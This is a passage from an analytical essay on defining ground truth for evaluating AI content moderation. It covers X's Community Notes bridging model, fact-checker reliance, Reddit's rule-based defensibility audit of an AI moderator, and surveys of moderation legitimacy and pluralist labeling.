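When the sixth rater, who is from the other camp, approves the note, the note intercept jumps to about 0.67. Politics can no longer explain the approvals, because it would predict that this rater dislikes the note. The model therefore has to raise the intercept to fit all six ratings.

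Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavy penalty to favor precision over recall, because they thought showing poor notes would do more damage to the community and to Twitter's reputation than failing to show good ones. But the example also shows that one person can have a large effect when ratings are scarce, as they were at first. The pilot began in January 2021, and after 45 weeks the median note had four ratings. The researchers dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.

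They also filtered raters by their record. After a first round of scoring, the software dropped anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many unhelpful notes, and then scored everything again. These filters removed about half of the raters and ratings. Community Notes documentation shows the 66% cutoff still in use in 2024. Like Dawid and Skene's method, the filter can penalize someone who saw an error that both camps missed.

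### What X has added since

X has added several checks to the original model. According to Community Notes' technical documentation (2025), X runs the same model on different subsets of the ratings. One version covers countries where the system is well established, another covers places where it launched recently, and others cover particular topics.

Raters can also tag a note as "incorrect". If that tag is unusually common among raters who the model predicts are unlikely to use it, the note must meet a higher threshold, and a strong enough signal blocks it entirely. The bridging argument applies here to criticism, since a note's natural supporters are hard to suspect of rejecting it out of partisanship. The documentation also describes a direct rule for rejection, under which X classes a note as not helpful if at least three raters on each side have rated it, their average rating is 0.4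 or lower on both sides, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or lower.

Other changes deal with verdicts that might not last. In March 2025 X held every note for at least 30 minutes to gather more ratings. If a separate model predicted that a note would later lose its "helpful" status, X could hold it for up to 180 minutes, though the bridging model still made the final decision. The minimum wait may since have changed, because Baxter said in 2026 that notes on new posts can appear in about 20 minutes. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation, X began piloting a new way of combining note scores in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

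Andreou and Sirivianos write that the 2026 system includes the extra models, the limit on the note factor, the filters on raters and tags, and a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. Every scoring model still places each rater on a single line.

### Other ways to measure agreement

A platform doesn't need a model like this to reward agreement across divides. The simplest alternative is to calculate each group's approval rate and rank items by the lowest one:

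score = lowest approval rate in any group

This would rank the four notes in the table B, D, C, A. An item ranks low if even one group dislikes it, whereas in X's system enthusiasm on one side can partly make up for dislike on the other.

Konya and colleagues used the lowest-approval score with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Participants wrote statements and voted on a sample of one another's, and software estimated the votes they hadn't cast. The researchers selected the statements with the most agreement across groups, had a language model condense them, and put the results to a final vote. Every statement in the final set had the support of at least 84% of participants on each side.

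This method requires someone to decide which groups count, and the more groups they include, the harder it is for a statement to pass. Suppose 75% of the public supports a statement, with no real difference between groups, and a platform samples 20 groups of 10 people. About four times in five, at least one group will show 50% support or less by chance. Konya and colleagues saw a related risk that a mistaken prediction about one subgroup could eliminate a statement that bridged the main divide, so they also used the Community Notes model and kept statements that did well by either measure.

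Polis is an online tool for public consultations. According to Wojcik and colleagues, it uses votes to sort participants into clusters with similar opinions and promotes statements that have high agreement across the clusters. Participants don't have to state their politics, but the software has to draw boundaries between clusters. Wojcik and colleagues avoided such boundaries by placing raters along a continuous line, so a moderate doesn't have to belong to either camp.

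Meta started with X's open-source algorithm and then changed it. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a submission to the Oversight Board, the company now measures "helpfulness" and "consensus" separately and combines them into one score. Helpfulness is the number of "helpful" ratings from contributors with enough rating history. Meta's *Community Notes* page (updated September 2026) says that the community, not Meta, decides what gets written and rated. But Meta chose the formula, and the same ratings could get a note published on one platform but not the other.

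### What the first tests measured

Wojcik and colleagues tested their algorithm on Twitter users who did not take part in the program. Some saw a potentially misleading post on its own and others saw it with a note, and both groups said whether they agreed with the post's main claim. A third group saw the post and the note and said whether the note was helpful.

In a December 2021 test with 38 notes and 7,387 people, those who saw a note chosen by the bridging method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than those who saw no note. Notes chosen by the old 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%, the same as the average for all the notes in the test. Bridging also improved how helpful people found the notes, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

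A second survey in April 2022, with 46 notes and 15,935 people, found a reduction of 26% and no significant difference between the parties. However, slightly under half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful, compared with nearly 80% of Democrats. In a separate experiment on the live platform, people who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post.

The 41% figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the December survey to choose among several algorithms, and the top scorer in such a comparison has usually benefited from chance. The April figure is a better estimate of the effect, but that survey included no notes chosen by the old rule. The evidence that bridging works better than requiring a large majority therefore comes only from the December survey.

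Both surveys measured whether notes changed people's minds, so a false note that led readers to reject a true claim would have scored just as well as an accurate one. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that notes "are not guaranteed to meet a minimum bar of accuracy". Their results support the claim that bridging finds notes that persuade people in both parties, but not the stronger claim that those notes are true.

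### From a helpful note to a correct decision

Community Notes raters judge whether a note is helpful, not whether the post is true or whether an AI system handled it correctly. A developer who uses published notes as ground truth for moderation therefore has to make several further assumptions.

Suppose X adds a note to the post claiming that the measles shot killed 900 children, and the note reads, "State records show no deaths from the measles vaccine last year." To conclude that the note is accurate, the developer must assume that raters reward accuracy more than style or familiarity. Wojcik and colleagues warn that people may reject a well-sourced note because it is badly written or sounds combative, and accept a weak one because it fits what they already believe. Bridging helps only with beliefs that the camps don't share.

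To conclude that the post is false, the developer must also assume that the note contradicts it. This note does, but Baxter said that many of the best notes add context to posts that are correct but misleading. A published note therefore doesn't by itself show that a post is false, and someone has to read the note to find out what it disputes.

Asking raters about the post directly would not fully solve this. In the April 2022 survey, people's ratings of a post's accuracy correlated only moderately (0.45) with their agreement with its main claim, and the correlation was lower (0.29) among people who had seen a note. The researchers suspect that some readers accepted that the claim was wrong but still rated the post as accurate because they felt it expressed a larger truth.

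To conclude that an AI system should have acted, the developer needs a rule for handling false posts. The measles post broke neither of the platform's two rules, so a system that removed it would have been wrong under those rules, even if the post carried an accurate note. On X, the raters only judge whether a note is helpful, and the company decides what happens to the post's author as a result. Coleman said that authors can no longer earn money from a post that carries a note.

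The absence of a published note is even harder to interpret. It may mean that the post was fine, that nobody wrote a note, that too few people rated the note, or that the camps disagreed about it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) argue in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that the system's design keeps notes from being published when the camps disagree. A developer who treated every post without a note as harmless would wrongly record a false positive whenever an AI system flagged a false claim that had no note because of such a disagreement.

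A platform could avoid these steps by asking people in both camps whether the AI system's decision was right. It would then need a default for when they disagree. X's default is to leave a disputed note unpublished. Depending on the default, the same ratings could lead to opposite outcomes for a divisive post. The post would stay up if the platform removed posts only when both camps wanted them gone, but it would stay down if the platform removed posts first and restored them only when both camps wanted them back.

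## The case for evidence and written rules over opinion

Some people want moderation to rest on evidence and written rules rather than opinion, because agreement across political divides does not guarantee that a note is true. In their view, evidence determines whether a claim is true, and the text of a policy determines whether a post breaks it. They consider ratings at best a rough way to find out what the evidence or the text supports.

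### Discovering facts and agreeing on them

Augenstein and colleagues associate community notes with negotiating facts, and professional fact-checking with discovering them through evidence. X's publication rule fits that description because a note stays hidden when the two camps of raters disagree about it, even if its evidence is clear.

Some raters also analyze evidence, for example by opening the linked death records before voting. The engineers who built X's system treat agreement among raters as a sign that a note is accurate, not as what makes it accurate. So the claim that facts don't depend on opinion doesn't settle whether crowds or professionals are better at finding them.

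Augenstein and colleagues need a further argument, about method, to justify favoring professionals. Their most important point is that the evidence on a claim often isn't online yet. A fact-checker can obtain unpublished evidence by calling a specialist or finding a witness. Volunteers facing such a claim tend to rely on what professionals have already written.

Professionals also reveal more about how they reached a verdict than volunteers do. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies fact-checking organizations, requires them to disclose their sources, methods and funding and to correct errors openly. Volunteers write notes anonymously, and a mistaken note stays up unless other users notice it and vote it down. But Meta requires every note to include a link that readers can check, and Augenstein and colleagues concede that professional fact-checkers often rely on intuition.

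### What fact-checkers think of notes

Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, interviewed 29 fact-checkers from IFCN-certified organizations operating in 41 countries. One called community notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented", and many others agreed. They liked that notes cover local stories and new claims that professionals have no time for, and some watch notes for leads. But they thought that volunteers lacked the expertise for difficult or contentious claims, and that waiting for opposing camps to agree made notes too slow.

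Many of them wanted volunteers to handle old photographs passed off as new, misattributed quotations and claims that someone has already debunked. Professionals would investigate claims that need expertise, divide people sharply or could cause serious harm. Bozkurt and colleagues add an AI system that sorts incoming posts and helps volunteers draft notes, but they have not tested the combination.

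These interviews are good evidence of how fact-checkers work and what worries them, but weak evidence of who is more accurate. Bozkurt and colleagues did not compare anyone's verdicts, and the fact-checkers were assessing a rival that threatens their authority and income. Still, the fact-checkers mostly wanted platforms to keep the notes, a milder conclusion than one would expect from self-interest alone.

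### Where Meta still asks experts

The Oversight Board reached a similar view after Meta asked it which countries to leave out when expanding Community Notes beyond the United States. The Board's 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, identifies the program's underlying assumption that if enough diverse and independent people rate notes in good faith, their consensus will approximate accuracy. The Board named places where this assumption may not hold, such as countries where organized groups run large numbers of accounts to spread deceptive information, but did not call it false. It could not test the assumption elsewhere because Meta had given it only limited data, and it did not judge whether notes work better than fact-checks.

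The opinion also describes decisions that Meta has never handed to users. Meta still removes false claims that are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with elections, and it asks independent experts whether such a claim is true and how likely the harm is. Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, a page updated in June 2026, confirms that this policy has not changed. Users decide only whether to add a note, which doesn't reduce a post's reach. Anyone grading Meta's AI on removals of dangerous misinformation would therefore have to use the experts' verdicts as ground truth.

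Meta told the Board that notes and fact-checks are "fundamentally different" because fact-checkers assess only statements of fact, while note contributors can add context to anything, including opinions. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, reviewed 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the US midterm elections. About a quarter concerned US politics, and many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. Some did correct false posts by politicians, which Meta used to bar fact-checkers from flagging.

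Volunteers also miss much of what professionals cover. An earlier article, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026), reported that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. The figure suggests that notes were not replacing that site's work, though one site's choice of claims is not a fair sample of all false posts.

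In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, where they could replace its professional fact-checking program, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement, partly because notes "often rely on" fact-checking.

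### How much notes depend on fact-checks

Two studies of X's public data measured this reliance by counting links. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) examined 664,000 English notes on posts that the note writers considered misleading. At least 5% linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes that raters found helpful and 1% among those they rejected. An earlier study found only 1.2%, possibly because it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and counted newspapers' fact-checking desks as ordinary news.

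*Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) examined 671,358 notes in 79 languages, counting only links to IFCN-certified organizations, and found such links in 3.2% of the notes.

| | Notes citing a certified fact-checker | Other notes |
|---|---|---|
| Number written | 21,530 | 649,828 |
| Published | 12.7% | 8.1% |
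| Rated not helpful | 1.2% | 3.8% |

Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful community moderation "heavily relies" on professional fact-checking, while Stewart and colleagues call the reliance minimal, although the two teams report similar numbers. Based on the figures in the table, about 5% of published notes cite a certified fact-checker, so "heavily" is hard to defend for notes in general.

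The case for evidence over opinion is easier to defend for conspiracy theories. Borenstein and colleagues found that notes on posts tied to a conspiracy theory or a broader false narrative were about twice as likely as other notes to cite a fact-check. One such post presented a NASA scientist's lecture as a terrifying "war document". The note linked to a fact-check explaining that the lecture covered how defenses might adapt to future threats. A note has little room to refute a whole theory, so the writer links to someone who has done it. For a misused photograph, a link to the original is usually enough.

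Counting links to fact-checks can understate or overstate how much notes depend on fact-checkers. A volunteer may read a fact-check, follow it to a court record and cite only the record. Another may already know the answer and add a fact-check to look authoritative. The higher publication rate of notes that cite fact-checkers doesn't prove that the citations helped. Fact-checkers choose claims that they can verify, and raters may agree more easily about such claims whatever the note cites. Italian notes cited certified fact-checkers more often than notes in any other major language, but X published 6.9% of the Italian notes that did so, compared with 8.0% of Italian notes overall.

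The supply of fact-checks may shrink because Meta pays for many of them. Stewart and colleagues report that only 27% of IFCN-certified organizations received no money from Meta and about 8% depended on it almost entirely. When the IFCN asked about the effects of Meta's withdrawal, 30% of organizations expected to produce fewer fact-checks, 29% expected to cut jobs and 8% thought they might close. These are forecasts, and the organizations have a reason to emphasize the harm. According to press reports cited by the Board, Meta renewed its contracts outside the United States for 2026 but reduced the funding.

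By a rough estimate from the table, X would lose about 5% of its published notes if every certified fact-checker closed and nobody wrote the notes that now cite them. The loss would be under 2% if volunteers wrote the same notes using other sources and X published them at the ordinary rate of 8.1%. Community Notes would survive either way, but the losses would fall mainly on health rumors and conspiracy theories, and on the 24 languages that have only one certified organization. The estimate leaves out the effect on volunteers who learn from fact-checks without linking to them.

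### Experts are judges too

Defenders of crowds reply that there are too few experts to do the job. The Board has found that fact-checkers never review the overwhelming majority of the content in Meta's queues for them. Augenstein and colleagues add that paying organizations by the number of fact-checks can tempt them to pick easy claims. The shortage of experts is a serious problem for a platform that has to act on millions of posts. It matters less to a developer who only wants to test an AI system, because a few thousand carefully investigated posts would make a good test set. The developer would have to choose those posts at random, though, since fact-checkers normally select claims that are spreading fast or could do harm.

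Many people also distrust fact-checkers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called them "too politically biased" and said they had destroyed more trust than they had created. A correction can be right even if people distrust the fact-checker, although distrust matters for legitimacy. To show that bias affected the verdicts, Meta would need examples of fact-checkers treating similar evidence differently depending on whom it hurt.

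Fact-checkers sometimes disagree. If two reach opposite verdicts on the same claim, at least one is wrong, so a professional's verdict cannot be what makes an answer correct. The position described here avoids this objection because it treats the evidence, rather than the expert, as the authority. But someone still has to interpret the evidence. A fact-checker's verdict, like a crowd's, is therefore a fallible indication of the right answer, and the choice between them depends on how often each is wrong and how much each costs.

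### Grading decisions by the rules

Questions about rules seem easier to settle without opinion because the platform already has the rules in writing. O'Herlihy and Català, who both work at Reddit, want to grade an AI system by whether its decisions follow from the rules, not by whether they match what a moderator did. Moderators fill gaps in the rules with context and habit. Grading by agreement with moderators therefore penalizes a model that fills a gap differently, even if its decision is just as consistent with the rules. They call this problem the Agreement Trap.

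To measure this, they gave a second language model, the auditor, a post, Reddit's platform-wide rules, the community's own rules, its past decisions and a proposed decision to remove or approve the post. The auditor wrote out its reasoning, cited a rule, weighed the precedents and stated whether the same rules could support the opposite decision. It then assigned one of these levels:

- **Robustly defensible:** an explicit rule clearly authorizes the decision.
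- **Plausibly defensible:** the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it.
- **Indefensible:** no rule supports it, or the reasoning depends on ideas that are not in the rules.

The auditor had to cite a rule before choosing a level. O'Herlihy and Català hoped this would tie the verdict to the text. They then calculated the share of decisions that were robustly or plausibly defensible.

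The full audit covered more than 193,000 AI decisions, none of which Reddit enforced. The main results come from a random sample of 26,902 decisions across 398 communities and a second sample of 19,899 that deliberately included more contested cases.

| | Random sample | Contested sample |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against moderators' decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensible decisions | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Rules could also support the opposite decision | 18.3% | 24.9% |
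| False negatives that were defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Matched the moderator but indefensible | about 6% | 5.8% |

The model looks poor when judged by F1 but good when judged by the rules, and about four-fifths of the violations it seemed to miss were defensible approvals. The bottom row shows cases where the model and the moderator agreed on a decision that the auditor could not justify from the rules. Ordinary grading would have counted these as successes.

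### A fairer comparison

O'Herlihy and Català present the gap between F1 and defensibility, 46.6 points in one sample and 33 in the other, as their central result. But F1 ignores posts that the model and the moderators both left up, while the defensibility score counts every decision. In the opening section's invented example of 1,000 posts, the system decided 97% correctly but had an F1 of only 0.73, a gap of 24 points without any ambiguity in the rules.

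A fairer comparison uses the share of decisions on which the model and the moderators agreed. They disagreed on 6,760 of the 19,899 contested decisions, so they agreed on 66%. The gap between this agreement rate and the 87.3% of decisions that were defensible is 21 points, not 33. O'Herlihy and Català do not give the number of disagreements in the random sample, where the gap could be much smaller. If moderators had removed 10% of those posts, and the model's precision and recall had both been 45.7%, the two would have agreed on 89% of decisions and the gap would be about 3 points.

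In the contested sample, the gap exists because the auditor judged 81% of the disagreements defensible. That standard is lenient because a false negative is an approval, which requires only that there be no clear violation, whereas a removal requires a rule that authorizes it. Ambiguous cases also count in the model's favor. Suppose a forum's only rule is "be respectful", and one user asks another, "Did you even read the article?" The moderator removes the comment and the model approves it. An auditor could reasonably call either decision plausible.

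When the rules support both decisions, a system that chose at random would get a perfect defensibility score while treating identical comments differently. A platform can therefore use the score to identify decisions that have no basis in the rules, but not to choose between two that do. If it wants consistency, it needs another way to decide those cases, such as binding precedents or a vote.

The study also partly supports the moderators' labels. Its figures imply that the auditor found about 19% of decisions indefensible when the model disagreed with the moderator, and about 9% when they agreed. So agreement between the model and a moderator is evidence that the rules support the decision, though far from proof.

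### A language model as auditor

All these results depend on the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. In an analysis of the contested sample, described in an appendix, the same model both made and audited the decisions, which O'Herlihy and Català warn can inflate the auditor's confidence. An auditor that simply preferred the model's decisions would have given them a high defensibility score, which is what the study found, although O'Herlihy and Català argue that the score would have been low.

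A test that varied the detail of the rules provides better evidence. The moderators of AskReddit, one of Reddit's largest communities, publish their rules as titles alone, titles with short descriptions, and full text with exceptions and examples. O'Herlihy and Català had the auditor judge the same 37,286 decisions against each version. With titles alone, it concluded that the rules could also support the opposite decision in 18.2% of cases. Descriptions cut this to 8.8% and the full text to 7.4%. For removals alone, the share fell from 32.0% to 10.2%. An auditor that merely favored the model's decisions would not be expected to change its conclusions as the rules became more detailed.

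The same test strengthens the wider case for written rules, because it suggests that some moderation disputes come from vague wording that a platform could fix. However, O'Herlihy and Català say that overly specific policies create loopholes, and that Reddit keeps its rules broad on purpose so that moderators can handle unforeseen situations.

None of this shows that the auditor applies the rules correctly. To check that, O'Herlihy and Català asked 121 people to rate 30 cases, and their ratings correlated with the auditor's at 0.66. The correlation is fairly strong, but it doesn't measure how often the auditor was wrong, and 30 cases are too few to tell whether it does worse on some kinds of content. The check also relies on pooled human judgment, which the method was supposed to replace as the standard.

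The auditor was often inconsistent on hard cases. O'Herlihy and Català ran it 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, half of which they had picked because earlier results were unstable. Even at the least random setting, it labeled the decision indefensible in 10% to 90% of runs for 44 of the cases. Their two automated checks caught 54 of 77 decisions with spurious justifications. Some of the justifications they missed cited a real rule but applied it to something it didn't cover, which can make a decision look better grounded than it is.

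Reddit also has an interest in the findings, because a platform can automate more moderation if most of its AI's apparent mistakes are not mistakes. O'Herlihy and Català propose allowing automatic enforcement only in communities where at least 90% of decisions are defensible and the rules could support the opposite decision in no more than 15%. This would cover 78.6% of the decisions they examined, and people would review the rest. They report that the share of indefensible decisions would fall from 5.66% overall to 2.72% in the automated part. They describe this as a 64.9% reduction in risk, but the two figures imply 52%. Reddit had not put the system into use when they wrote.

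### What the rules leave out

Even a perfect auditor could not decide every case from the rules alone. O'Herlihy and Català define a defensible decision as one that someone can derive using only the post, the rules and the precedents. Applying a ban on false claims about vaccine deaths, for example, requires outside evidence about the deaths, which is why Meta consults experts when it enforces its misinformation policy.

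Unwritten norms are a harder problem. Some of the defensible disagreements arose because the model followed the written rules while the moderator enforced an unwritten norm, though O'Herlihy and Català do not say how many. Removing posts for breaking such a norm seems unfair if users had no way of knowing about it. But if everyone in a grief support group understands that jokes about death are unwelcome, a model that approves one because no rule forbids it gets the group's standards wrong. The moderator's decision may then be the better guide, and the rules may need revising to match it.

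Rules can also be bad. If a platform banned all criticism of its owner, its AI system could remove every critical post, and each removal would be robustly defensible. Decisions under a rule against "anything that harms the community" could score well too, because moderators could use it to justify almost any removal. A high score shows the decisions follow from the rules, but it gives no reason to think the rules are right.

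A platform can try to justify its rules by appealing to higher ones. The Oversight Board judges Meta's policies against international human rights standards. Under those standards, governments can seldom restrict false speech that falls short of causing imminent harm, and the Board prefers that Meta answer such speech with labels or added context instead of removing it. This gives Meta a reason for its threshold beyond its own rules. But people also wrote the human rights treaties, and governments had to agree to them. Some defenders of the treaties would say they record rights people have whether or not anyone agrees. Others would say the treaties bind because people accepted them, and on that view the justification of a written rule eventually depends on human judgment about what speech to allow.

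## The case that the public sets the standard

Neither evidence nor the text of a policy can show whether a platform should host the post claiming that the measles shot killed 900 children. Some people think the public's judgment is the standard for such questions, and that there is no independent answer to discover. In their view, an AI system's decision on a norm question is right if it matches what the public wants.

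In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski contrasts the weight of Galton's ox, which anyone could check, with the emotion in a sentence. If one reader hears gratitude and two hear approval, the first is not necessarily wrong. If a developer thought of norm questions this way, and a good survey found that 62% of users wanted the measles post left up with a correction, the developer would count that as the right answer and mark a removal as an error.

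The argument for this view is usually democratic. Platform rules limit what billions of people can say and read, but few of them helped write the rules. People disagree about the rules because they value free expression, safety and respect differently, and expertise in law or medicine doesn't entitle anyone to rank those values for everyone else. So the people who live under the rules should have a say in them. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore applies this reasoning to AI as a whole and objects to plans that leave its future to economists, policymakers and technology leaders. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) add the practical reason that the people a system harms most are well placed to recognize the harm.

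The democratic argument gives platforms a reason to consult people, but people can be entitled to a say and still be wrong. Voters, for example, are entitled to choose a government and can choose a bad one. Anyone who claims that the public can't be mistaken also has to explain what makes a speech rule right.

### Right because people approve

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. For moderation, the same question is whether the public approves of a decision because it is correct, or whether the decision is correct because the public approves of it.

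If people approve of a moderation decision because it is right, something other than their approval makes it right, and their approval is evidence that can be mistaken. If their approval is what makes the decision right, they can't be wrong, but they also have no reason to approve of one decision over another. A ban on posts by an unpopular religious group would then be right only as long as most people wanted it. People don't argue about moderation as if that were so. They offer reasons meant to change each other's minds, which would be odd if the right decision depended only on how many people were already on each side.

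Public approval seems to settle some questions. If members of a film forum want spoilers banned for a week after a release, a week is the right length for that forum, and a month would be right if they preferred a month. Whether a word counts as an insult also depends largely on how people use and hear it. But approval doesn't seem to settle other questions. Publishing the address of a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband would be wrong even if a poll favored it.

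A more careful version of the view replaces approval with fair agreement. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people aligning AI with human values should look for principles that are widely considered fair, using a procedure that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. On this version, the ban on the religious group can be wrong if the group had no fair part in the decision. But an ordinary poll also counts for less, because what people click in a few seconds is only evidence of what they would accept after a fair procedure, and that evidence can mislead.

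### Whom people want to decide

Researchers have also asked the public who should make moderation decisions. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) expected people to prefer juries of users to panels of experts, reasoning that juries are independent and democratic. They showed 93 US Facebook users real posts that divided opinion, some containing misinformation and others hate speech or incitement to violence. Each post came with a randomly chosen decision to remove it or leave it up, and a randomly chosen description of who had made that decision.

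Expert panels scored highest for legitimacy, about 1.7 points above user juries and 1.8 above algorithms on a scale with a range of 20 points. Participants worried that jurors would impose their own opinions and that nobody would vet them properly. About half named the algorithm as the most impartial of the four processes, but more people called it the least trustworthy than called it the most trustworthy. The sample was small. Stanford HAI's later summary, *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation* (2022), somewhat overstates the result by reporting that participants also considered expert panels more legitimate than paid contractors. The study's pairwise test found no significant difference between those two.

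Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, ran a much larger survey, with 3,000 Americans, in the summer of 2023. Each participant rated 20 imaginary juries whose task was to decide whether content deserved the label "harmfully misleading". There were nine kinds of decision-maker, including a coin flip for comparison. These were the average ratings when jurors decided separately and lay jurors had passed no test:

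| Who decides | Legitimacy, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Three specialists in the subject, such as health professionals | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Three professional journalists | 3.7 |
| Three laypeople from a politically balanced jury | 3.6 |
| Three laypeople from a nationally representative pool | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
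| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |

Martel and colleagues found that lay juries were rated higher when they had 30 members instead of three, when jurors had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and, for most juries, when they could discuss the content. With all three changes, the representative and balanced juries both scored 4.2, the same as specialists who decided separately and slightly below the 4.3 for specialists who could talk to each other. When participants had to choose between two juries, they picked the best lay juries 67% to 68% of the time and the specialists with discussion 66% of the time. Increasing a jury from 30 members to 3,000 made no further difference, although averaging would favor the larger jury if its members judged independently.

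Republicans trusted experts less than Democrats did, but they still rated experts above basic lay juries. They rated the best lay juries above experts, while Democrats rated those juries below experts. Martel and colleagues question whether Meta's decision to drop professional fact-checkers reflects what even its right-leaning users want. Their results support that doubt if the alternative is three ordinary users. The results provide less evidence about Community Notes, which the survey didn't include.

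There are two reasons to doubt that these preferences undermine the case for letting the public set the standard, even though they seem to show that the public would rather leave it to experts. First, whether content is misleading is largely a question of fact, on which people would naturally value expertise. Second, both studies asked who should decide particular cases, not who should write the rules. Someone can consistently want citizens to decide what a platform forbids and specialists to apply the rules, much as voters elect legislators and leave trials to judges.

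### Explanations and outcomes

People might trust a correction more because other users wrote it. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) tested this with 1,810 Americans and 36 posts, half of them misleading. One group saw the posts alone. Depending on their group, the other participants saw the misleading posts with a bare warning from experts, a bare warning from the community, or a real note from X that explained the problem.

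On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the expert warning, 0.57 for the community warning and 0.63 for the note. People trusted a warning without an explanation slightly less when it was attributed to other users, and the researchers credit the note's advantage mainly to its explanation. They didn't test an explanation written by experts, which people might have trusted just as much or more. The notes also did the most to help people recognize misleading posts. Participants included supporters of both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and on average they trusted corrections less when the misleading post suited their own politics.

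People judge a decision's legitimacy more by whether they agree with it than by who made it. In the study by Pan and colleagues, decisions that people strongly agreed with scored about 7.4 points out of 20 higher on legitimacy than those they strongly disagreed with, roughly four times the gap between expert panels and user juries. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* reports a similar result from an experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan. Getting the outcome they wanted was the most consistent reason participants called a decision legitimate. It made little difference whether an algorithm, a human moderator, a government agency or a civil society group had decided. Legitimacy was highest when users could contest an algorithm's decision and it went their way, but it fell significantly when such a decision went against them,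 even though they could contest it.

A platform could therefore raise its legitimacy score by giving the majority what it wants. On a post that splits users evenly, about half will be inclined to call any decision illegitimate. Martel and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling participants to suppose they disagreed with the jury. This is closer to measuring legitimacy, since an institution is legitimate only if people accept its right to decide even when they lose. But participants were imagining an abstract decision, and people who lose a real dispute about a post they care about may be less forgiving.

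### Keeping the disagreement

So far, "what the public wants" has meant one answer per post. Pluralists think a single answer discards much of what people said. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made an early case for keeping the whole spread of answers. They asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed, such as "treats", "prevents" or "causes". Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but workers split between "treats" and "prevents" for one that mentioned that antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War and that DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. The split was useful information because it reflected the vagueness of the sentence.

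Aroyo and Welty therefore record how many workers choose each relation instead of keeping only the most common choice. If 13 of 15 people choose the same relation for a sentence, the sentence is a clear example of it. If the votes are spread across several relations, the sentence may be ambiguous or the categories may be poorly defined. A worker who constantly disagrees with everyone, even on clear sentences, is probably careless. In their experiments, the pattern of answers stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence, so the usual practice of asking one person would have missed it.

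They also found that medical experts were no better at the task than the crowd. One sentence said only that a doctor had identified the relationship between hemophilia and a joint disease. Experts marked it as saying that one causes the other, because they knew that to be true. Crowd workers read the sentence more literally, as the task required.

Aroyo and Welty conclude from such cases that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely tied to agreement. Their experiments don't support that, because whether antibiotics cure typhus doesn't depend on how people read a sentence about it, even if what the sentence conveys does. The results are more relevant to whether a comment comes across as a threat or an insult, where readers' reactions are part of what a moderator needs to know. Even there, a vote count doesn't show why raters disagree. A joke may be ambiguous, or raters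 may understand it and differ over whether a platform should allow it.

Developers have been slow to take up the idea. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on labeling from 2020 to 2025 and argue that the standard approach to ground truth still treats human disagreement as technical noise.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a platform deciding whether to remove a comment needs to know who finds it toxic, as well as how many people do. A majority vote lets the largest group determine the label, even if nobody decided that it should. Suppose 100 people label a comment about a minority. Of the 80 who don't belong to the minority, 30% call it toxic, and of the 20 who do, 90% call it toxic. That makes 42 votes out of 100, so the label is "not toxic". On a jury with equal numbers from each group, the expected share would be 60%, and the label would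 change to "toxic".

Jury learning lets a developer choose the jury openly. The software learns from past labels how each rater tends to judge, and predicts how that person would rate a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The software draws raters who fit, predicts each one's verdict, repeats the draw many times and combines the results. It can also show which jurors would dissent and find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. The developer can also vary the jury by subject, for example by including more religious people when a comment concerns religion.

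Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for toxic comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members found among the raters in a large existing dataset. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The researchers' model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard system.

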